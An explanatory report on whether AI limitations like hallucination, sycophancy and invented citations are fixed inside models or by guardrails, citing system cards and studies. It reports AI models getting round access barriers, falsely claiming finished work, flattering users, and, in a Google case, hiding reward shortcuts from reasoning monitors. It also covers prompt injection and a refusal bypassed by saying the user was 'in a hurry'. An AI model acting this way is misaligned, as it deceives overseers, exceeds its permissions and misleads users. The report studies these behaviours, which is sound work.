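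The tester has to remove the product's standing instructions as well as the search engine. Cautious might abstain only because those instructions tell it to, and its closed-book results would not show this if the instructions stayed in place. Cautious might also have learned to decline only the kind of question it was trained on. That fix would be in the model but narrow, and questions on new subjects would reveal the limit.

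### With browsing and without

OpenAI published a comparison of this kind for GPT-5 in 2025. Two charts, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, give the share of false claims in long answers. LongFact asks for detailed explanations of concepts and objects, and FActScore asks for biographies. These are the results for the reasoning version of GPT-5 and for the older o3, in per cent:

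| Test | o3 alone | o3 with browsing | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 5.9 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| LongFact, objects | 7.9 | 5.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| FActScore | 24.2 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 1.0 |

GPT-5 made fewer false claims without browsing than o3 made with it on all three tests, so browsing cannot explain the difference between the models. Browsing still reduced false claims in both, especially in biographies, where it removed about three-quarters of each model's false claims.

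The table does not show whether GPT-5 resembles Cautious or Informed. A model can lower its share of false claims by leaving out whatever it is unsure about. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* also counts correct claims. On prompts from real ChatGPT use, the share of incorrect claims fell from 12.7% for o3 to 4.5% for GPT-5, while the number of correct claims per answer fell only from 7.7 to 7.2. So GPT-5 was not simply saying much less. But the chart covers only answers with browsing, and a model that can look things up has less reason to leave them out.

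The separation is easier for short questions. In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI reports both accuracy and hallucination rate for two versions of the model on SimpleQA. The August 2025 version answered 46% of questions correctly and 49% incorrectly, and abstained on the remaining 5%. The October version answered 44% correctly and 52% incorrectly, and abstained on 4%. The later version therefore made slightly more errors without giving more correct answers.

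Comparisons like these hold only within one test. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) repeats later figures from OpenAI's documentation, which lists average hallucination rates of 10.9% for GPT-5.2, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 and 16.8% for GPT-5. GPT-5.2's rate was lower when it could browse. Someone who compared its 10.9% with GPT-5's 3.7% on FActScore would wrongly conclude that the newer model was worse.

Removing the tool can also show that a fix in the model is real but incomplete. In an article on Human Progress, a researcher who works on literature search reports that GPT-5 without internet access invented or garbled half as many citations as GPT-4o, but still got 39% of its citations wrong.

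### Why the two effects do not add up

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is less helpful on this point than the GPT-5 charts. Its results for conversations where users had flagged an error do not separate answers given with browsing from those given without it, so they do not show how much of Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol depends on search.

For unintended actions, such as unauthorised purchases or leaks of private data, the same card does make the separation. OpenAI ran the models in simulated workplaces with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when to stop and ask for the user's approval. Users get this policy by default. The share of runs with an unintended outcome was:

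| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

These are errors of action, but the same calculation works for hallucinations. Without the policy, the new model, Astra, had an error rate 15.4 percentage points lower than Sol's. With the policy, which is how people use the models, the difference was only 5 points, because Astra avoids many mistakes that the policy would have prevented in Sol anyway. For the same reason, the policy reduced the error rate by 10.8 points for Sol but only 0.4 for Astra.

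When a fix and a guardrail prevent the same errors, there is therefore no single answer to how much of the improvement is in the model. A laboratory needs to publish all four figures, because publishing only the results with the policy would understate the change in the model, and publishing only those without it would overstate the change for users. OpenAI also trains Astra to follow the policy, so the guardrail itself depends partly on the model's weights.

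Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on model training, safeguards that act while the model runs, and monitoring after launch. Its risk assessments concern misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI. This division does not by itself show which layer accounts for Argon's low share of false answers on AA-Omniscience. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview reports separate tests for factual and input hallucinations. These tests sort errors by kind but do not show whether the model or the product prevented them.

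### The developer interface and the chatbot

Companies usually offer a model in two forms. Consumers use a chatbot, which may add standing instructions, filters and search. Developers use an application programming interface (API), through which their own programs send text to the model. The API is closer to the bare model, so a protection that works in the chatbot but not in the API must be a guardrail.

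A tester who finds a difference between ChatGPT and the API may have compared two models with different weights. In GPT-5's system card, OpenAI explains that a router in ChatGPT chooses which version of GPT-5 answers each question, and that a smaller version takes over when a user reaches a usage limit. Developers choose a version directly through the API.

Companies have repeatedly pointed to this difference when outsiders criticised their models. After researchers tested election questions through APIs, a Meta spokesman called the findings "meaningless" because they did not match what people see in a chatbot (Fortune, 2024). According to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, Anthropic said that its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the API later. Proof News also found that the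 same Claude model answered differently in the chatbot and through the API.

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned tests of seven chatbots and search assistants, using common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Its founder, Gardner (2026), reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that, in an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. About one in three of Claude's answers on how to vote were wrong or out of date, compared with one in four of Microsoft Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

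McQue (2026) covered the tests for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the testers had done part of their work through the API. The testers replied that they had separately compared Claude's answers in the API and on the web and found them comparable.

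Anthropic's reply implies that the safeguards are guardrails, since a fix in the weights would be active in both places. If the testers are right, those guardrails also did little on the web to prevent wrong answers about voting. But the testers' comparison was internal, so outsiders cannot judge how close the two sets of answers were.

Even if the results from the API and the web matched perfectly, they would not show where the errors came from. In one case, the registration deadlines Claude gave for a Michigan congressional district were later than the real ones. Claude may have answered from memory, found an outdated page or misread a correct one. To find out, a tester would have to ask the question with search on and off, both through the API and on the web, then read the pages Claude found.

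The seven services in the study gave an average of about ten citations per answer, so many of the answers clearly used search. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, describe a similar problem in more than 3,000 voter guides from six chatbots, which they analysed for The Washington Post. The errors often came from websites with wrong information that appeared to have been written with AI. OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged for partners to supply reliable election information, but this did not prevent significant errors. A model that answers well closed-book can still fail when it uses search, because it also has to recognise bad sources.

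Anthropic also told NPR that it had recently changed Claude's default instructions on its own website to improve replies to people who ask for voting advice. This is also a guardrail, because a developer who builds a voting app on the API does not get those instructions. They concern whom to vote for, so they would not correct a wrong deadline.

### Taking away something the model needs

A tester can also remove part of the question. For GPT-5's launch, OpenAI deleted all the images from CharXiv, a test of how well models understand charts in scientific papers. o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. OpenAI attributes such answers to the rewards used in training.

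This test isolates honesty about ignorance unusually well, because neither knowledge nor searching can help a model correctly describe a missing chart. In the invented example, Informed would probably do no better on it than the old model, while Cautious might do much better. A model that declined every question about a chart would score perfectly, so the tester should also ask the same questions with the images in place.

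A product can prevent some of these errors without changing the model. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), an essay Hetzscholdt credits to Claude, describes how an upload can fail and leave the model with an empty or shortened text and no error message. A program that checks whether the file arrived, and alerts the model if it did not, would stop many invented summaries. This program would be a guardrail, and a tester could get around it by deleting the file after the check.

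OpenAI has since applied the same idea to tools. In one test in the Astra card, the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool does not work. The model fails if its final message does not admit this. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions that its products use to discourage such false claims, so the improvement comes from the model itself. But a tenfold difference could mean a fall from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%, and the first would matter much more to users.

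In a related test of programming tasks, Sol made false claims about its work four times as often as Astra. These included claims to have completed or checked something when it had not. Progress between versions has not been steady. According to Hetzscholdt's essay, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of attempts in an outside test. That figure is not comparable with GPT-5's 9% on missing images, but it suggests that a model can learn to report one kind of gap and still fail to report another.

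These results come from the tests that most clearly separate the model from its surroundings, but readers can easily miss them because OpenAI does not report them under hallucination. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, has separate sections on hallucinations and deception, and the Astra card covers the broken search tool in a section on deceiving users. However, a model that confidently describes a missing chart is also hallucinating.

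### When the model has learned to search

Some training teaches a model when to use a tool, which makes the result hard to classify as a fix or a guardrail. Before the midterms, Anthropic tested whether Claude searched the web when asked about candidates, voting procedures, polls and election dates, using more than 200 questions in three variations each. Claude Opus 4.7 searched for 92% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. A model can learn to recognise when a question needs current information, and that ability is in its weights. But if its training data end before a candidate enters the race, it cannot name that candidate without search, however well it judges when to search.

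It helps to separate the decision to search from the search itself. Suppose the developer of Searching also trains it to look things up when it is unsure. With the search engine connected, it might still score 80 right, 10 wrong and 10 abstentions. The informative result is what happens when the tester disconnects the search engine:

| Result without search | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
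| The model has learned only to call the tool | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| The model has learned to recognise what it doesn't know | 50 | 10 | 40 |

If the model admits that it cannot check when the tool is removed, training has produced a fix in the model for false statements, although the user still needs the tool to get an answer. If the benefit disappears with the tool, only the guardrail was preventing errors. OpenAI's broken-search test comes close to measuring this difference, but it checks whether the model admits that search is unavailable, not whether the facts in its answer are correct.

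A high rate of searching is weaker evidence, because a model that searched before every reply would score 100% on Anthropic's questions without recognising what it does and doesn't know. Testers could rule this out by adding questions that need no search, such as the capital of France. They would also have to remove any standing instruction to search, since either training or the prompt could produce the same percentage. Answering without a search isn't always an error either, because a model can know the date of an election from text written years before the vote.

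### Tests that a model can learn to pass

A model may do well on a test only because its training included something similar, so OpenAI wrote some of Astra's tests after training had ended. In one, the model meets a barrier during a work task, such as a message denying it access. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. This test measures respect for restrictions rather than truthfulness, but the precaution is just as important when testing for hallucination. For example, calibration that a small model learned on trivia barely carried over to mathematics.

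Testing in another language also helps show how far a behaviour extends. Gardner reports that 32% of the Spanish answers about voting were a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Testing only in English would have underestimated how often Spanish speakers get no help, whether the cause is the models or the products.

More troublingly, training may change what a model reveals while leaving much of its behaviour in place. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes such a case at Google. During one training run, a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended, accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

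If those percentages are shares of all the shortcuts taken, then out of every 100 shortcuts before the penalty, the model would have discussed 89 in its reasoning and left 11 unmentioned. After the penalty, it would have taken about 54, discussing 35 and leaving about 20 unmentioned. Total shortcuts would have fallen by about 46%, while those visible in the reasoning would have fallen by 61% and the hidden ones would have almost doubled. Google gives the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes while reasoning.

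The same doubt affects one of OpenAI's results. In a simulation of programming work inside the company, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. OpenAI identified the misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning, and the same card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to write incriminating information there. Some of the drop may come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning. The tests with the broken search tool and the access barriers are more convincing because they are based on what the model did or told the user.

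A laboratory would make the equivalent mistake with hallucination if it counted how often a model sounds uncertain. Training could teach the model to add "I may be wrong" to both true and false answers. If the laboratory checked the answers against the facts and counted abstentions separately, it would find that nothing else had changed.

### What inspection can add

Examining a model's internals could, in some cases, show whether a fix is in the model or around it. If the features that mark a name as unfamiliar also trigger refusals when no tools or instructions are present, the caution is in the model itself. Researchers have traced such mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku and in small open models, but only for some prompts and some kinds of question.

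Anthropic has become less ambitious about fully explaining a model's mechanisms, which has proved difficult. Jack Lindsey, first author of the Haiku study, announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that his team would concentrate on safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into readable text has gone better. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that do this in production, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

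Inspecting a model's internal activity can support the evidence from behaviour but cannot yet replace it. If a translated pattern of activity suggests that a model has detected a missing file, a tester still has to delete the file and see what the model writes. A monitor that reads this activity is itself a guardrail. If it detects an invented citation and the product withholds the answer, the reader is protected, but the model has still invented the citation.

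## Which other limitations of language models have gone, and which have lasted?

Researchers have documented many other weaknesses in language models, such as miscounting letters, flattering users and overlooking facts in long documents. Some of these have almost disappeared from recent models. Published studies are a poor guide to which ones, because most of them describe old models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 studies that compared language models. The median age of the models was 15.6 months when the studies appeared online, and 69% of the 2026 studies tested models that were at least a year old.

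Queen and Zou (2026) of Stanford University, in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated old tests on new models to find out which of 50 widely cited findings still hold.

### Fifty findings tested again

The findings date from late 2022 to late 2025, according to *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more* (Gubailovsky, 2026), an article in the Russian magazine TechInsider. Queen and Zou repeated each test on 20 models, large and small, open and closed, that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026.

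For each finding, they used the original set-up, measured the effect in every model and fitted a trend line by model release date. The relative effect is the line's value on 30 September 2026 as a fraction of the effect in the original paper, so 1 means the effect is as strong as it was and 0 means it has gone. A claim expires when a fifth or less of the effect remains. For example, if a paper found that models failed 50% of the time, the claim expires once the line falls to 10%.

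By this rule, 22 of the 50 claims (44%) have expired, 17 (34%) have weakened, eight (16%) persist and three (6%) have strengthened. Most of the expired claims concern tasks that models used to fail, while those that persist or have strengthened are mostly about preferences and judgement. The three strengthened claims are that models favour their own work when acting as judges, adjust their praise to the user's preferences, and choose some numbers too often when asked for random ones.

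Some of the claims that no longer hold are about how models behave rather than what they can do. Older models leaked private details when they summarised meetings, and they more often failed to answer in Arabic than in English. They also preferred abstracts written by AI, but according to the fitted trend, that preference has since reversed.

Gubailovsky reports that the expired claims lasted about 16 months after publication on average. The claim that models reason for too long about simple arithmetic expired soonest, after six weeks. The claim that models stereotype Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

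That average leaves out the 28 claims that have not expired, so it understates how long findings usually last. Gubailovsky also reports that about 60% of the weaknesses were still noticeable in new models two years after publication. Queen and Zou state that most of the claims had faded within 15 months, but they count weakened claims as well as expired ones. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about the study, Turner (2026) overstates the result by saying it shows that most claims fail within a few months.

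### Invented references

In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then tried to find all 636 works it cited. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) recounts their finding that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models and found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference, though some other models still do. Turner reads the results as showing that the leading models' rate of invented references is at or close to zero.

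Much of this improvement came early. GPT-4's rate of 18% was already a third of GPT-3.5's, so the limitation would have counted as "weakened" when the original study appeared.

It is unclear whether the newer models could search the web during the test. The version of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5 could not, so a faithful repetition would leave search out. If the newer models could look up titles, their low rates would be little evidence of how they perform without search, and the improvement might not be in the models themselves.

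A separate experiment without search suggests that the models themselves still have the problem. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked models to supply it. The 26 models came from eight developers, and the newest dated from May 2026. Overall, 55.4% of the responses named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

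This task is harder than writing a literature review, where a model can choose the works it remembers best. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference the researchers removed was itself invented, so the models had no original to recall, although a real paper might still have suited the passage. Topaz and colleagues also finished their tests by July, before Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came out. Their results are therefore compatible with the near-zero rates, but they show that those rates depend on what the model has to cite.

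The same experiment shows that a model without search can improve by inventing fewer of the references it gives or by declining more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never declined, and invented 13.0% of its references. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time and invented a reference in 10.2% of its responses, the lowest share of any model. But it invented 21.3% of the references it did give, a higher share than Sonnet 4.5. Its caution also seems to have reduced how often it named a real paper. It can have done so in at most 37.7% of its responses, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 named a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6%.

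Larger models did better, which fits Kalai and Vempala's suggestion that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles. Alibaba's Qwen3 gave a real paper with a working identifier in 0.9% of responses at 8 billion parameters and 12.9% at 235 billion. Across all the models, only 51.7% of references to a real paper with a working identifier listed its authors correctly. In the rest, the model usually got the first author right and invented the others. A test that checks only whether a work exists would miss these errors.

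Progress has been uneven in law. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT. The early GPT-4o models were much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1 was significantly worse than the early GPT-4o models, hallucinating 6.57% of its citations. Newer models also cited more cases per document, so readers had more to check.

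Search doesn't remove the problem either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the web addresses that models and research agents cited. Between 3% and 13% had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages, and had probably never existed.

Queen and Zou classify hallucination in niche subjects as a limitation that has weakened but not expired. The contrast with references fits the singleton argument, which applies to obscure facts but not to widely listed titles. The problem of invented software packages has also only weakened, although packages are easy to check.

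### Letters, sums and long texts

Models used to have trouble counting the Rs in "strawberry", but Gubailovsky reports that they now almost always give the right answer, three. DeepSeek-R1 tends to spell words out, which is one way to fix the problem in the model itself.

The "strawberry" question became so famous that some models may have memorised the answer. A model that spells words out should also handle unfamiliar or invented words, but one that has memorised the answer may not, so testers need words that nobody has discussed online. Pictures remain harder for models and caused most of the errors on *Humanity's First Exam*.

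The claim about arithmetic that no longer holds concerns sums in unusual number bases. In base nine, 7 + 5 is written 13, meaning one nine and three ones. A model that relies on the sums it has seen most often will write 12. To get 13, it has to apply the carrying rule in an unfamiliar base, which it can do by working through the digits one at a time.

Developers can easily train a model to do arithmetic because a program can check the answers, so the fix is probably in the model. Products can also give the model a calculator or let it run code, which would be a guardrail.

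Earlier models also often missed a fact in the middle of a long prompt, even when they could find the same fact near the beginning or end. Queen and Zou find that this effect has disappeared. Developers can reduce it by training models on longer texts, which is a source fix, while a product can select the relevant passages so that the model doesn't have to read the whole document. The test requires the model to read the long text, so training seems the more likely explanation.

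Finding one fact is only part of using a long text, however. Models still have trouble with instructions spread over several turns of a conversation, though less than they used to.

### Events after the training data ends

Developers can train a new model on more recent text, but it will still lack information about anything that happens after that text was written. The lasting remedy is still search, which is a guardrail around the model.

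Models often treat whatever they have never seen as if it did not exist, though not knowing about an event need not lead to a false statement. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether models could tell real references from invented ones. Mistral Large wrongly rejected 25% of the real papers from 2021 to 2023, and 79% of those from 2024 and 2025. It caught 95% of the invented papers in the newer set, compared with 72% in the older one, but only because it rejected nearly everything.

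Two of the models did not do much worse on recent papers. Their training data may have been newer, or they may have been more cautious about unfamiliar titles. Training can increase that caution, but a model still needs search to find the paper.

### Giving way to users and flattering them

Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean both giving in to a user who objects and praising the user's ideas. These two behaviors have changed in opposite directions.

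In early 2025, *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues) tested versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on mathematics and medical questions. It found sycophantic behaviour in 58% of cases, including cases where the model changed a wrong answer to a right one. Queen and Zou now classify as expired the claim that models abandon correct answers when challenged.

That verdict depends on the kind of challenge. *Who Flips?* tested seven frontier models by giving them a coherent argument for a wrong option after they had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. The test deliberately left out social pressure, such as a user who insists. The models changed their answers in between 17.5% and 97.3% of cases. A model may therefore have learned to resist a user who merely disagrees but still give way to a bad argument that is well written.

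When a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, the fix has to be mainly in the model, because it had the right answer to begin with. Training can reward it for keeping the correct answer, and developers can check the result against a known solution. A second model could also review each change of answer as a guardrail, but it might accept the same bad argument.

A model's praise can't be checked against an answer key. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after releasing it because users complained that it praised all their ideas, including harmful ones. Gubailovsky recounts that the company admitted relying too heavily on users' immediate ratings in training. Restoring the earlier version removed the worst of the flattery but not the reason models flatter.

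A study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science* found sycophancy in all 11 leading systems it tested. Fortune (2026) reports that people trusted and preferred the chatbots more when the chatbots justified their convictions, so the harmful behaviour also keeps people using the product. In one example from the study, reported by The Decoder, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention commendable and the lack of bins unfortunate.

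Even the least flattering model in that study approved of users' behaviour far more often than people did. A developer could change this with a source fix, such as rewarding candid answers instead of popular ones, or with a guardrail, such as a standing instruction to be critical. Neither has been enough so far, since Queen and Zou find that the tendency to fit praise to the user's preference has become stronger than in the original study.

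### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in something a model will read, such as a web page, an email or a document. Turner mentions a research paper containing an invisible instruction for an AI reviewer to recommend the paper. The model receives the user's request and the document as one sequence of tokens, so it has to work out which instructions to follow.

Queen and Zou classify susceptibility to prompt injection as weakened. Developers can train a model to treat instructions inside a document as information about the document, not as commands. This is a fix in the model itself, but an attacker can keep looking for wording the training did not cover. Products therefore add filters, limit what the model can do, and require the user's approval before important actions. These guardrails can reduce the damage even when the model follows an attacker's instructions.

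### The verdicts beside the remedies

The verdicts below are Queen and Zou's, but the classification of the remedies was added for this report. A question mark means the classification is doubtful.

| Limitation | Verdict | Main remedies | Where the remedy sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscounting letters | Expired | Spelling the word out | Model |
| Arithmetic in other number bases | Expired | Working step by step; calculators and code | Model (?) |
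| Missing facts in the middle of long texts | Expired | Training on longer texts; selecting passages | Model (?) |
| Inventing references | Expired | Better recall and abstention; search | Model and guardrails (?) |
| Giving up correct answers when challenged | Expired | Training to keep a correct answer | Model (?) |
| Hallucinating in niche subjects | Weakened | Abstention; search | Model and guardrails |
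| Inventing software packages | Weakened | Abstention; looking the package up | Model and guardrails (?) |
| Obeying hidden instructions | Weakened | Training; filters and limited permissions | Model and guardrails |
| Praising what the user prefers | Strengthened | Rewards that do not depend on approval | Model, so far without success |
| Not knowing recent events | – | Search | Guardrail |

Most of the limitations that have expired have a remedy in the model, while those that have weakened tend to need guardrails as well. Flattery is the clearest exception, because developers could reduce it in the model, yet it has grown. The pattern is tentative, because four of the five expired cases are marked with a question mark, the ten rows are a selection from a much longer list, and a fix in the model is easier to name once we know that the weakness has gone.

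### How much weight the verdicts can bear

Queen and Zou chose widely cited claims, which are not typical of research on language models. A striking failure attracts both citations and attention from developers, who may fix it sooner than an obscure one. Even if the 50 claims were a random sample, the margin of error on the 44% would be about 14 percentage points. Claims from 2022 have also had three more years to expire than claims from 2025.

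Claims about people may last longer than claims about what models can do. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) points out that one new release can overturn a ranking of models, while a finding about students' trust or how a hospital works may stay informative much longer.

The fitted trends hide differences between models. Suppose an effect originally appeared 50% of the time, and four of the five newest models never show it while the fifth shows it 40% of the time. Their average is 8%, so a trend line at that level would count the claim as expired, even though users of the fifth model would hardly notice any improvement. Queen and Zou acknowledge that an expired effect can remain strong in individual models. The oldest model they tested dates from July 2024, so if an effect faded before then, they could not directly observe when.

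A claim can also count as "expired" while the error is still too common to ignore. The claim about references could expire at a rate of 11%, a fifth of the original 55%, which would still mean about four invented references in a list of 40. The newest models appear to do far better than this, but the "expired" label alone does not guarantee it.

Many of the tests were written for weaker models, and developers may have trained newer models on the published questions. A model can pass a test and still have the weakness it was meant to detect. The error may reappear with a longer document, a more persuasive objection or a request for one particular paper. The problem is worst for prompt injection, because attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working. A model that resists the attacks in a 2023 paper may still be vulnerable to one written this month.

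## What does the distinction predict about a given limitation?

A verdict that some limitation has gone holds for the models and conditions of one test. To predict what will happen in other products, or in later models, we need to know what removed it. The argument has four steps:

1. A source fix should hold in every product that runs on the same weights.
2. A guardrail helps only in products that include it, and only while it works and somebody pays for it.
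3. A limitation that developers have merely compensated for should therefore look solved where the guardrail runs, and return where it is absent, broken or too costly.
4. The two cases need different forecasts. After a source fix, we should ask whether developers will keep it in the next model. With a guardrail, we should ask how many products will include it and how well it will work there.

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) gives an example of the third step. Zyskind took 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. When GPT-6 Astra had to judge whether anyone had studied them before, it correctly judged 98% to be unstudied, but its ordinary answers said so plainly only 8% of the time. The rest made the questions sound partly studied. Zyskind then built a fixed answer from the model's judgement and separate checks of the papers it cited, which raised the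 share of clear answers to 95%. Without this procedure, Astra's share of clear answers is still 8%. Better models have not helped so far. Across 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had a larger gap between their judgements and their answers.

The voting tests before the 2026 midterms fit less well, because the testers found Claude's answers comparable on the web and through the API. This result does not refute the third step, since a safeguard that doesn't address wrong deadlines can't reduce them. But it shows that knowing a guardrail exists is, by itself, a poor basis for a forecast.

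When Meta defended itself against a 2024 election test, it also implied that its chatbot had a protection that the bare model, Llama 2, lacked. According to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Llama 2's developer guide warned that safeguards could harm the model's performance, which gave developers a reason to leave them out.

### Who makes this argument?

The description of Anthropic's free course, *AI Capabilities and Limitations*, does not predict which limitations of language models will last. The course covers four properties of these models: next-token prediction, knowledge, working memory and steerability. By the end, learners should be able to recognise what kind of unexpected output they have and "respond with a targeted fix", which is something they do with a current model. Stanford University IT's summary of the course, also titled *AI Capabilities and Limitations*,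 describes it in the same way and makes no such prediction either.

An unofficial study guide, also called *AI Capabilities and Limitations*, describes hallucination as "not a bug to be fixed", but this wording is not Anthropic's. The guide also claims that the risk of losing facts in the middle of a long text "never fully disappears", though Queen and Zou found that this effect had largely disappeared.

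In Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), Lance Martin argues that a harness contains assumptions about what the model cannot do, and that these assumptions go out of date. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools, manages its context and includes its guardrails. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could take in, so engineers cleared the text and started afresh. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had the problem, and the resets became "dead weight".

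Another engineer at Anthropic tested the same idea on a system for building complete applications. The engineer first cut the system back drastically, but it performed worse and it was unclear which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time worked better. Opus 4.6 no longer needed software that divided the work into short stages, but it still planned too small an application without a separate planner.

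Both engineers advise colleagues on what to remove. They recognize that a better model can make a guardrail unnecessary, but they do not offer a way to predict which guardrails will remain necessary.

### Four questions for sorting a limitation

We can tell where an error is likely to appear today by whether its remedy is in the model or in a guardrail around it. That is less useful for predicting whether developers will be able to move the remedy into the model by 2027, for which we need to examine the limitation itself.

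If the necessary information is not available in training, a source fix can at most teach the model to abstain. If it is available, a fuller fix is possible but not guaranteed, because a model may not use what it has learned. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and found that all of them sometimes failed to use knowledge that they showed when probed for it. Learning that the information is missing is therefore more informative than learning that it is available.

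**Can a program check success?** Reinforcement learning needs rewards for a great many responses, and these are easy to supply when a program can run the code or compare the answer with a known solution. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that a program can check and on open-ended ones. When they tested whether agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. According to The Decoder, Andrej Karpathy draws a similar contrast between a free voice assistant that fumbles simple questions and a coding model that can reorganise an entire codebase.

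Kapoor and colleagues write about automating research, but the contrast also exists among hallucinations. A program can easily check a date against a reference list, but checking whether a long explanation represents its sources fairly is much harder.

Still, the second question does not sort limitations neatly. Queen and Zou classify five of nine claims about reasoning as expired, and six of eleven about sycophancy and deception, which is almost the same share. Developers also have to choose to work on a problem. In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up*, the computer scientist Mark Finlayson says that companies spend their time on models that "respond to observed problems". An easily checked error that nobody complains about may last longer than a well-known one that is hard to measure.

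**Does an adversary adapt?** Nobody is trying to make a model get a stranger's birthday wrong, so a fix that works this year should not face a new attack next year. Other limitations do face adversaries, who can look for ways around a fix. According to Bot Mutiny, NPR asked five chatbots to recommend candidates, and all of them at first declined. NPR got around most of the refusals by telling the chatbots that the user was "in a hurry", and after two or three prompts four of the five supplied lists. Search, a guardrail that corrects innocent errors, can also introduce deliberate ones, because political campaigns now write web pages in the hope that chatbots will repeat them.

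**Will the tool be present in use?** A tool may be left out because of its cost. On one of the Anthropic engineer's projects, a program for making video games, the full harness cost over 20 times as much as a single agent. The expense was easy to justify there because the single agent's game didn't respond to the player's controls, but few people would pay 20 times as much for the answer to a casual question. A tool may also be missing because a developer didn't connect it, a company's security rules forbid web access, or the search service is down.

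Here are rough answers for three limitations:

| Limitation | Information in training? | Can a program check it? | Adapting adversary? | Tool present? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | Usually | Yes, by looking up the work | No | Often |
| False details about obscure facts | Once or never | Only where the developer has the answer | Rarely | Often, but it may find nothing |
| Events after the training data ends | No | Yes, once a record exists | Sometimes, as in elections | Usually in chatbots, less reliably elsewhere |

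### Invented citations by the end of 2027

The leading models themselves should largely stop inventing citations. Titles of published works tend to appear many times in training data, and a program can reward a model for citing works that exist. Some recent models already invent almost no citations when writing a short literature review, though this is an easy task and they may have had access to search.

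The harder test by Topaz and colleagues, in which models had no search, allows a clearer forecast. The lowest rate so far is from a model that invented references in 10.2% of its responses and declined more than half of the time. There seems to be about an 80% chance that, by the end of 2027, at least one leading model will get below 5% while naming a real paper in more than half of its responses.

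The forecast would be wrong if every leading model stayed above 5%, or got below it only by declining most requests. Low rates in products with search would then come from a guardrail.

Models will probably keep citing real sources that don't support their claims for longer than they keep inventing titles. Rewarding accurate citation requires judging what the source means, and even the best checker in *HalluHard* disagreed with human readers about one claim in eight. A model trained on such a reward would learn some of the checker's mistakes.

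### False details about obscure facts by the end of 2027

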